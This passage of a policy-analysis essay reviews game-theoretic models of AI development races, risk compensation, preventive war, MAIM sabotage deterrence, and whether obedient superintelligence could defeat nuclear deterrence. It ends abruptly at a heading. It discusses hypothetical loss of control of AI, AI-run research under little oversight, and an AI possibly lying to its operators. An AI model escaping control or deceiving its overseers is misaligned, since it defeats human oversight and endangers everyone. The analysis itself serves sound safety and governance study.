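*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) sets out a simple version. It resembles the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but any number of teams can compete and the highest score always wins. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s. As before, the winner's s is also the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

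In this model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If s is the probability that the winner's AI works, then winning instead of losing is worth s × e. This first-mover gap grows as control becomes more reliable.

Consider first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ times the amount given up, and the extra chance is worth s × e. The cost is more danger in the cases where the team wins, which with n equal teams is 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

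s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. A third team would raise it to 50%. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 would bring it down to zero, even though the teams would still be competing.

The quantity μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with skipping precautions. If μ is large, a weak team can't catch up by skipping precautions and has little reason to try. If μ is close to zero, skipping precautions decides the race, so no team takes any.

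Less obviously, more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any capabilities. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak reduces safety to compensate. It is 42% if everyone knows everything, because the leader can then work out how much safety it can keep and still win. That amount is its lead divided by the enmity level e, so a narrow lead produces a dangerous AI.

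This is compatible with Emery-Xu and colleagues' more favourable view of public information, because they did not extend that view to highly decisive races, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model even the smallest lead is decisive. Public information can still be safer than private information in that model if enmity and μ are both low.

Every team in this model has to race, and someone always builds the AI. The teams choose only how careful to be. So unlike the RAND model, this model can't show whether better control would tempt a cautious state to start racing. It is more useful for studying how racers respond when the technology becomes safer.

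### Cheaper precautions and safer shortcuts

Armstrong and colleagues' formula is easy to adapt to include a safety breakthrough, which they don't model. For the two teams that face a 25% chance of disaster, a breakthrough might mean that a team loses 0.8 points of its score for complete safety instead of 1. Both teams would then take more precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 6%.

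Alternatively, a breakthrough might make shortcuts less dangerous, so that at any given safety level a team runs only 80% of the risk it ran before. If the teams didn't change their behaviour, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. But because a shortcut now adds less risk and still gives as much speed, each team lowers its safety level from 0.75 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 40%.

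This is risk compensation, which means acting more boldly because doing so has become safer. In the usual examples, seat belts and bicycle helmets, the bolder behaviour normally offsets only part of the safety benefit. In this calculation it outweighs the benefit. The risk peaks at 57%, when shortcuts have become about 43% safer and both teams have abandoned all precautions. After that they have no precautions left to drop, so further improvements reduce the risk. It returns to the original 25% only when shortcuts are a quarter as dangerous as they were originally.

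Progress on control could make precautions easier, for example through a quick test that reliably detects a disobedient AI, or it could make shortcuts safer, through a training method that makes even a hurried, poorly tested system more likely to obey. Many methods would probably do some of both, so it is hard to predict how racers would respond to "better alignment" without knowing which precautions it would let them skip.

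### A bold version and a cautious version

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its dangers. Two rival states compete for a strategic advantage, and each learns more about the technology over time, partly by luck. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a less powerful version that it understands better. For example, it might choose between drones that select their own targets and drones that wait for a person's approval. The more powerful version improves its chance of victory but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides. Both states consider a disaster worse than defeat, and "enmity" is the model's term for how bad defeat would be.

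A safety advance makes each use of the powerful version less dangerous. It can also lead states that had been avoiding that version to start using it, which may raise the overall risk.

An example with made-up numbers shows how. It leaves out the option of waiting and uses the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice*, with enmity at 0.5. Two equal rivals each choose between a cautious version, with a 5% risk of disaster, and a bold version, with a 25% risk. As before, only the winner can cause a disaster. If both choose the same version, each is equally likely to win, but a bold rival beats a cautious one 75% of the time.

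If both sides are cautious, each can expect 0.71. A side that went bold alone could expect only 0.68, so both stay cautious as long as each expects the other to. If engineers cut the bold version's risk to 15%, going bold alone is worth 0.76, and both sides switch. The bold version is now much safer, but switching to it from the cautious version triples the risk per attempt, from 5% to 15%. Each side can now expect only 0.64, so the safety advance has left both worse off and turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

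The risk over a whole race may rise less steeply than the risk per attempt, because a weak technology can fail harmlessly and its owner can try again. Suppose a cautious attempt achieves nothing half the time and a bold attempt achieves nothing 5% of the time. A state that kept trying until something happened would cause a disaster 10% of the time with cautious attempts and about 16% of the time with bold ones, a much smaller increase than in the risk per attempt.

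In the toy example, the rivals switch to the bold version when its risk falls below about 21%. Further safety improvements then help, because both sides are already using the most powerful version they have. But the bold version's risk must fall below 5% before the race is safer than it was at the start.

Enmity changes the switching point, because a state that strongly fears losing will accept more risk to avoid it. The next table is based on the assumption that both sides stay cautious whenever joint caution is stable.

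| Enmity | Both go bold if the bold version's risk is below | Chance of disaster with bold risk at 25% | At 15% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

Between bitter enemies, in the bottom row, safety research reduces risk as intended, because both sides were already using the dangerous version. Friendlier rivals were more cautious to begin with, so safer technology can lead them to take more risk. They are still at least as safe as more hostile rivals in every column, so the result is not an argument for hostility. Stafford and colleagues conclude more generally that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

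In the toy example, making the cautious version safer doesn't have this drawback. If its risk fell from 5% to 1% while the bold version's stayed at 25%, both sides would have more reason to remain cautious. Stafford and colleagues suggest that safety researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version of a technology. For AI, that could mean making limited systems very reliable before trying to make the most capable ones somewhat safer. However, a method that makes limited systems safer may well do the same for the most capable ones.

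In the toy model, the rivals are equally advanced, but the incentive to take risks changes when one is behind. Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is closer to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Sharing knowledge with this second kind of laggard could therefore make the race safer, but sharing it with a rival far behind could add a competitor.

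### A breakthrough that everyone shares

In Tan's model, giving safety methods to a rival reduces the fear that drives a race. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a 2022 tool from the AI governance research institute GovAI, starts from a less hopeful scenario. Researchers discover how to align many, but not all, AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. Several years later, companies are deploying systems that are just as risky as before.

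Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Robert Trager, explains this as risk compensation under competition. The breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets companies build more powerful systems without accepting more risk than before. A company that chooses not to build them may lose to one that does.

This stops at what the group calls the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. A company already at the boundary can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so the breakthrough reduces its risk. The group concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, since those are the companies likely to be at the boundary. For companies below the boundary, only a large safety improvement is sure to reduce risk.

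Modeling Cooperation also thinks it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The calculation with safer shortcuts relies on similar assumptions, that the danger falls at every safety level and that the slightest difference in score decides the race. It shows that safer technology can raise total risk, but losing only part of the safety benefit is more plausible.

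Gan's model of three AI laboratories illustrates how large that loss might be. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remains in all these cases, but the scenario is illustrative, and other assumptions could give quite different figures.

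Some of this speeding up happens even without competition. Under Gan's common rule, which sets one pace for all three laboratories, the same improvement also leads them to speed up, though their chance of catastrophe still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. A single careful owner would presumably speed up too, since safer work gives less reason to wait.

A breakthrough could have a more lasting effect if it stopped safety from becoming harder as AI became more powerful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. In their model, safety is proportional to

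(spending on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ),

and performance is proportional to spending on performance raised to the power β. A high θ means a large "safety tax", because each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. With identical developers, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β and safer if it is smaller. If both exponents are 0.5, the dividing line is a θ of 1.

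An alignment method that kept working as systems grew more powerful would lower θ. If it lowered θ far enough, cheaper computing would make AI safer instead of more dangerous. A method that worked only on today's systems would not lower θ. But Jensen and colleagues also treat developers who believe that safety is cheap as less safety-conscious, because they see less need to spend on it. A widely announced breakthrough could encourage that belief even if the method stopped working at the next level of capability.

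There is little direct evidence about how people respond to safer technology in a race. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides a weak test. If risk compensation were strong, players whose maximum risk of a setback was 10% should have chosen the unsafe option much more often than players whose maximum was 60% or 90%. They did choose it somewhat more often, but from the second round onwards the difference was not statistically significant in analyses that also controlled for the opponent's last move and the players' positions. Modest changes in safety, in either direction, might therefore affect behaviour less than the models predict.

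### When control is nearly perfect

Risk compensation can't cause many accidents if control is so reliable that even the boldest system almost never fails. The toy example supports this, but preventing accidents may not solve the whole problem. The next table returns to an enmity of 0.5 and keeps the cautious version's risk at 5%.

| Bold version's risk | Gain from going bold if the rival is cautious | Chance of disaster | Each side's expected payoff |
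|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.03 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.04 | 15% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 1% | 0.74 |

As the bold version becomes safer, the chance of disaster rises and then falls, but the incentive to choose that version only rises. When it is almost perfectly safe, accidents are rarer than they were at the start, yet each side has more reason than ever to try to get ahead of a cautious rival. A government that judged a control method only by the number of accidents it prevented would overlook this growing incentive.

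The table also assumes that the bold version is the last one. Racers who had made it safe would probably build something more powerful, and near-perfect control of one generation of AI might not extend to the next. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement helps researchers push the performance boundary outwards. This omission matters a good deal for AI because a developer that trusts its systems can let them do more of the research. The rivals could then face the same choice again, with a new version whose risks they had not yet reduced.

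Very fast progress on safety does not necessarily end the race either. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the danger rises in proportion to how far AI has got ahead of safety. If it rises slowly enough as that gap grows, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The race would be less dangerous, though, because the firms would get ahead of safety only gradually.

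The toy example holds enmity fixed, but control could also change it. Suppose that as the bold version's risk fell from 25% to 1%, enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8 because a rival's obedient AI made defeat much worse. The gain from going bold against a cautious rival would then be 0.22, compared with 0.15 if enmity had stayed at 0.5. Both sides would go bold, and each could expect about 0.59, down from 0.71 when the bold version was too dangerous to use. Both would be worse off despite having almost eliminated accidents, because each would have an even chance of losing to a rival whose AI worked.

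## Katzke and Futerman: dangers that remain when the AI obeys

In the models so far, the worst thing an obedient AI can do to a state is help its rival win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe two other dangers that arise even if no AI ever disobeys. A rival may go to war to stop a state's AI project, and the people who run the project may end up ruling their own country. *The Manhattan Trap* responds to those who want the United States to build superintelligence through a new Manhattan Project. It accepts the assumptions behind that plan and argues that they count against it.

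### What the case for racing assumes

The plan assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual gains or interfere before the gains became decisive. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

The plan also assumes that states understand all this and act on it rationally. The paper uses defensive realism, a theory in which states care most about survival and security and don't seek to expand. The theory fits the usual argument for racing, that the United States must not find itself at China's mercy.

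Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly can reject their argument, but then has much less reason to race.

### War over an unfinished project

A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would see the rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished. Since a full nuclear war would be as bad as defeat, Katzke and Futerman expect a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that its rival would rather lose the project than escalate. In one war game they cite, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

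They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not grasp what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win. That requires a very close race, which leaves no spare time for safety.

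Tighter security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the AI and erasing the American lead, but China would then have more reason to use force.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

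The risk of preventive war therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper for RAND, Burdette and Demelash examine what makes such a war more or less tempting. The newsletter Import AI summarised their finding as that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It added that explaining AI's importance to officials could therefore make them more willing to strike.

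Reliable control could have the same effect, because a government that doubts its rival's control can hope the project will fail by itself. Suppose the rival would use a superintelligence it controlled for conquest, and an uncontrolled one is equally likely to fail harmlessly or to be as bad for the government as conquest. If the chance of control is 50%, a government that waits faces a 75% chance of ruin. If control is certain, the chance of ruin rises to 100%, which strengthens the case for attacking.

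This example follows Katzke and Futerman in treating conquest and loss of control as equally bad for a state. If loss of control meant extinction and a state could survive conquest, solving control could make a rival less willing to attack, because it would remove the outcome the rival feared most.

### Loss of control, and power at home

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is both more harmful and more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. It is more harmful because an AI that can defeat every army also threatens the state that built it. It is more likely because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, a decisive lead requires very fast progress, and control methods that worked before such a leap might fail after it.

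In this account, the same leap in AI capability that gives a state a sudden lead also creates the risk of losing control of the AI. If a control method kept working throughout the leap, the state could have the lead without that risk.

Such a method would do nothing about the concentration of power at home. Whoever commanded a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreign armies. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. A secret, hurried project would leave little time to work out those principles and allow no public debate about them. Aschenbrenner feared permanent totalitarian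 rule, and Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

This danger, like other kinds of misuse, grows as control becomes more reliable. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a loss to the state. They don't consider how it affects the incentives of the particular leaders who decide whether to race, and who may expect to command the AI themselves. For some of these leaders, more power at home would be a reason to race.

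Legislators, judges, generals and rival agencies in the same country would have the opposite interest, because they could lose their influence. They might obstruct the project if they recognised the danger in time, though secrecy would make that harder.

### Why the paper calls the race a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers make the race a trust dilemma, or coordination game. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. (The table in the paper fits this ranking only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the usual order, restraint would be best even against a rival that races.)

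With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This is why the paper says verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman are also fairly optimistic about verification. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal military secrets. Inspecting a superintelligence project might avoid this problem, since the project would need enormous data centres that are visible from outside, and the economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

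Reliable control might also make inspection harder. If AI just short of superintelligence were obedient, companies and armies would probably use it for almost everything. Inspectors would then struggle to tell a forbidden project from ordinary business.

Another of the paper's examples shows how much the United States would have to trust China to hold back when loss of control is the only danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would be as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its own survival would build. If engineers cut the 10% risk to 1%, the United States would hold back only if it thought China's chance of building was below 1%. Improving control would make restraint much harder to justify, unless the United States also feared war or a coup.

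### Whether the trust dilemma survives reliable control

According to Katzke and Futerman, both states would prefer restraint if racing carried a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. If any one of these risks is enough, the trust dilemma would remain even after researchers had solved the problem of controlling AI.

A rough calculation tests this. Suppose a victory without any of the three dangers is worth 16. A state that races alone has an even chance of avoiding each danger, and gets nothing if any of them occurs, so racing alone is worth 2. If both states race, each is equally likely to win, so the race is worth 1 to each. Both values match the payoffs in the paper. The table removes one danger at a time and keeps the value of joint restraint at 10.

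| Dangers that count against racing | Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| War, loss of control and concentrated power | 2 | 11% |
| War and concentrated power | 4 | 25% |
| War only | 8 | 67% |
| None | 16 | No level is enough |

Solving control moves the states from the first row to the second. The game is still a trust dilemma, but each state needs more than twice as much confidence in the other. If leaders don't mind concentrating power in their own hands, the states are in the third row, where only fairly strong verification would reassure them. In the last row, racing alone is worth more than joint restraint, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

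A rival's alarm could offset the effect of better control. If solving control reduced the chance of avoiding war from a half to a quarter, racing alone would again be worth only 2. The states would be about as cautious as before, but out of fear of each other rather than of the AI.

The result depends most on how much a state values victory. A state that wanted only security might value victory no more than joint restraint, which is worth 10. Racing alone could then never be worth more than joint restraint, even with perfect control and no risk of war. But if leaders wanted dominance enough to value victory at more than 20, the third row would already be a prisoner's dilemma.

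Defensive realism is therefore the most important premise, and there is some evidence against it. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. Rendall and colleagues note the Trump administration's announced goal of "global AI dominance".

Even a state that wants only security may prefer winning the race if it expects joint restraint to collapse. An agreement that might fail in ten years offers less safety than permanent superiority. The trust dilemma therefore persists under reliable control only if states want security more than dominance and expect restraint to last.

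Other risks could also support restraint. The shared risks that make cooperation possible in Root's model include misuse and the spread of AI to more actors, and both would remain if AI became obedient.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The table treats war as ruinous for the state that races. An attack that destroyed only its project would do much less harm and might therefore deter it less. The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on such attacks. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and the expectation of sabotage is meant to discourage states from trying.

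Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests some version of this may happen by default. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

The proposal appeals to the fear that a rival will control its superintelligence and to the fear that the rival will fail to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list both as incentives for MAIM.

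Most of the reasoning, though, concerns an AI that obeys. After naming both fears, Hendrycks and colleagues say that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI and will act before a rival can "weaponize a superintelligence against them", which the rival could do only if it controlled the AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) keep the same emphasis in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal. They begin with new weapons and the loss of nuclear deterrence, and argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They then discuss loss of control as another possible result of letting AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, and one that gives even a state's allies reason for alarm.

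If control over AI became reliable, rivals would still have their main reason for sabotage, but allies would lose much of theirs, and a state planning an attack might find less international support.

Reliable control would also make the threat of sabotage less effective. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 10, sole possession of an obedient superintelligence is worth 16, and an uncontrolled one is worth 0, ignoring the danger of concentrated power. Suppose also that sabotage stops three projects in four, and that a state whose project is stopped returns to joint restraint. If the chance of control is 50%, racing has an expected value of 9.5, so the state holds back. If control is certain, the expected value rises to 11.5, so the state races. To deter it, sabotage would have to leave the state at least 2 worse off than under joint restraint.

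### Objections to MAIM

Writing for RAND in 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from developing AI, because the state would lose about as much by halting its programme itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), that sabotage wouldn't harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

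Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to prevent a race. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused inspections, other states would know it was hostile and could consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes deterrence depend less on the loss of a project and more on the threat of a wider conflict. Reliable control would make that threat more necessary, because winning the race would be worth more.

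Critics also doubt that states could tell when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), object that the red lines are unclear, that states can't see enough of each other's work and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Jason Ross Arnold's main objection, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. Abecassis adds that once AI systems took over AI research, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

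Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply about attribution. MAIM works by stopping a dangerous project, so it can succeed even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and say that most projections have such research taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also answer that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of striking first makes errors about a rival's progress more harmful.

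Reliable control would also make more states want to cross the proposed red line, because they could trust their AI to run the research. Other states would then have to use sabotage to stop projects that fear of an accident would previously have prevented.

The threat might be least stable if cyberattacks stopped working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would depend on missiles alone if leading projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues more broadly that MAIM never reaches an equilibrium and raises the risk of miscalculation.

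### The alternatives of 2026

Mazarr returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, apparently written in early 2026, after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. He still doesn't find MAIM's threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Peace then depended on the ability to retaliate, but MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

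Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and defend its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or restrict progress.

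This advice conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja had already warned that an opaque and heavily protected race would cause panic. They also thought that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

The two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven progress across fields and no single moment that offers complete dominance. If he is right, even a perfectly obedient AI would give its owner only a limited lead, and a rival could safely wait. He concedes that leaders might still act rashly if they believed in a sudden leap. Rendall and colleagues are more open to a sudden leap, and suggest that the use of AI coding agents to build new AI may already be an early stage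 of an intelligence explosion. In that case, resilience would protect the leading project just when its rivals had most reason to stop it.

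## Whether an obedient AI would give its owner a decisive advantage

Most of the arguments so far assume that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Tan, for example, assumes that nobody could credibly retaliate against the owner of an obedient AGI. If that is wrong, reliable control adds much less to the value of winning, because even a perfectly obedient AI might be unable to defeat a nuclear power.

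An obedient AI would give its owner a decisive advantage only if the owner also had a large lead over its rivals. The lead would have to last long enough for the owner to turn new ideas into working weapons, and those weapons would have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

### How large a lead, and for how long

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. They imagine numbering successive levels of AI. The owner of a level-30 system might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Building a lead of many levels is hard if catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, as it would be if extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Followers can also catch up by training their models on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, which may require only ordinary customer access.

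In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would keep finding more efficient ways to train their successors, and the leader's gains might compound faster than others could copy them. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary rate.

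Reliable control that lasted through an intelligence explosion would answer Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection about losing control of AI that improves so quickly. It would make the prize for winning the race more likely to exist and more useful to its owner. It would still be uncertain whether each improvement to the AI made the next one easier or harder.

### From designs to deployed forces

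A brilliant design has no military use until somebody builds it, as the political scientist James Fearon stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. Even a perfect plan for a drone swarm would require factories, production lines and an army that had learned to use the swarm. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests.

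Building or modifying weapons can take many years. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make weapons much cheaper, even without better robots, because so much aerospace work is intellectual. He thinks the cost of developing and making military hardware could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. As part of his evidence, he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration and sales.

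Those shares alone do not support a tenfold fall in costs. If AI did all of that work for free, between 31% and 51% of the costs would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

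The size of the saving matters most for missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a new nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. He then supposes that AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. A rich country might then outspend a poor one, but it would have no special advantage over an equally rich one.

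### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Fearon mainly argues that economic and technical superiority stopped being enough for conquest once states had nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. It also has not disarmed, despite the enormous American lead in wealth and weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

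An obedient AI would therefore have to help its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or block nearly everything the rival launched in return. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 after examining each part of a nuclear force. The table lists the methods that they and Pimpale consider, along with possible responses, including some of Fearon's.

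| Part of the deterrent | How AI might help defeat it | How its owner might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Radar satellites that detect wakes, lasers that reach about 200 metres down, and underwater drones that follow each submarine | Quieter submarines, decoys that play recorded submarine noise, and patrols in protected home waters or even large lakes |
| Mobile launchers | Software that finds the vehicles in satellite images and other intelligence | Netting over roads, dummy vehicles, movement under cloud, and attacks on satellites |
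| Missiles in flight | Tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit | Decoys, manoeuvrable missiles, nuclear torpedoes, and bombs smuggled into the enemy's country |
| Command networks | Cyberattacks that delay or block the order to retaliate | Systems with no outside connection, deep bunkers, and sealed orders carried on submarines |

Many of these responses are cheap and need no advanced AI. They also don't have to work every time, because the attacker needs almost complete success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has ten submarines and a hundred mobile launchers, and that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 33% chance of destroying them all. A 90% chance of doing so would require about a 99.9% chance against each target. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads,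 and a missile defence that stopped 95% of them would let ten through.

The assumption of independence favours the defender, though. If one breakthrough made every submarine visible, the attacker would tend to succeed or fail against all of them together, and its overall chance of success could be much higher than 33%.

Command networks may be the weakest part of a nuclear deterrent. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that approach their targets from low orbit, concludes that an attack that destroys a large fraction of American nuclear forces is extremely hard to imagine. It presents a sudden strike that kills the president and the other leaders who would order retaliation as the greater concern. States have prepared for the loss of their leaders too. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the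 country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe officials who said that an AI could locate every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president surely would not if the AI might be lying. Reliable control would remove that doubt, but an honest AI can still be wrong, and nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's whole arsenal. An owner with full control of its AI might still not dare to use this advantage.

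### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Fearon's case depends on rivals having time to respond, and during parts of the Cold War they responded slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even so, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once. If technology advanced much faster, a similar delay might be more dangerous, and Lalwani concedes that a sudden leap in AI could change the answer.

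Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, are more worried than Fearon about timing. If AI speeds up science while changes to a deterrent still take a decade, they think it might become impossible to stay ahead of an adversary's new methods. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. This would probably preserve deterrence, but they acknowledge it could start a destabilising arms race.

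The countries most at risk would be those with the fewest kinds of nuclear forces. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in tracking them could leave it exposed while Russia and China still had mobile launchers. Fearon's argument doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. An obedient AI might let its owner dominate much of the world without giving it a fully decisive advantage.

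Rendall and colleagues have a broader objection to Fearon, who doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They add that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

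This is a good reason not to be confident, but it gives little support for racing. Fearon points out that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to safely trust even their own government with it. The sensible policy would then be to stop all work on such AI everywhere. On the available evidence, a decisive advantage over a major nuclear power looks unlikely unless AI progress is very sudden, which nobody can rule out.

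### Stealing an obedient AI

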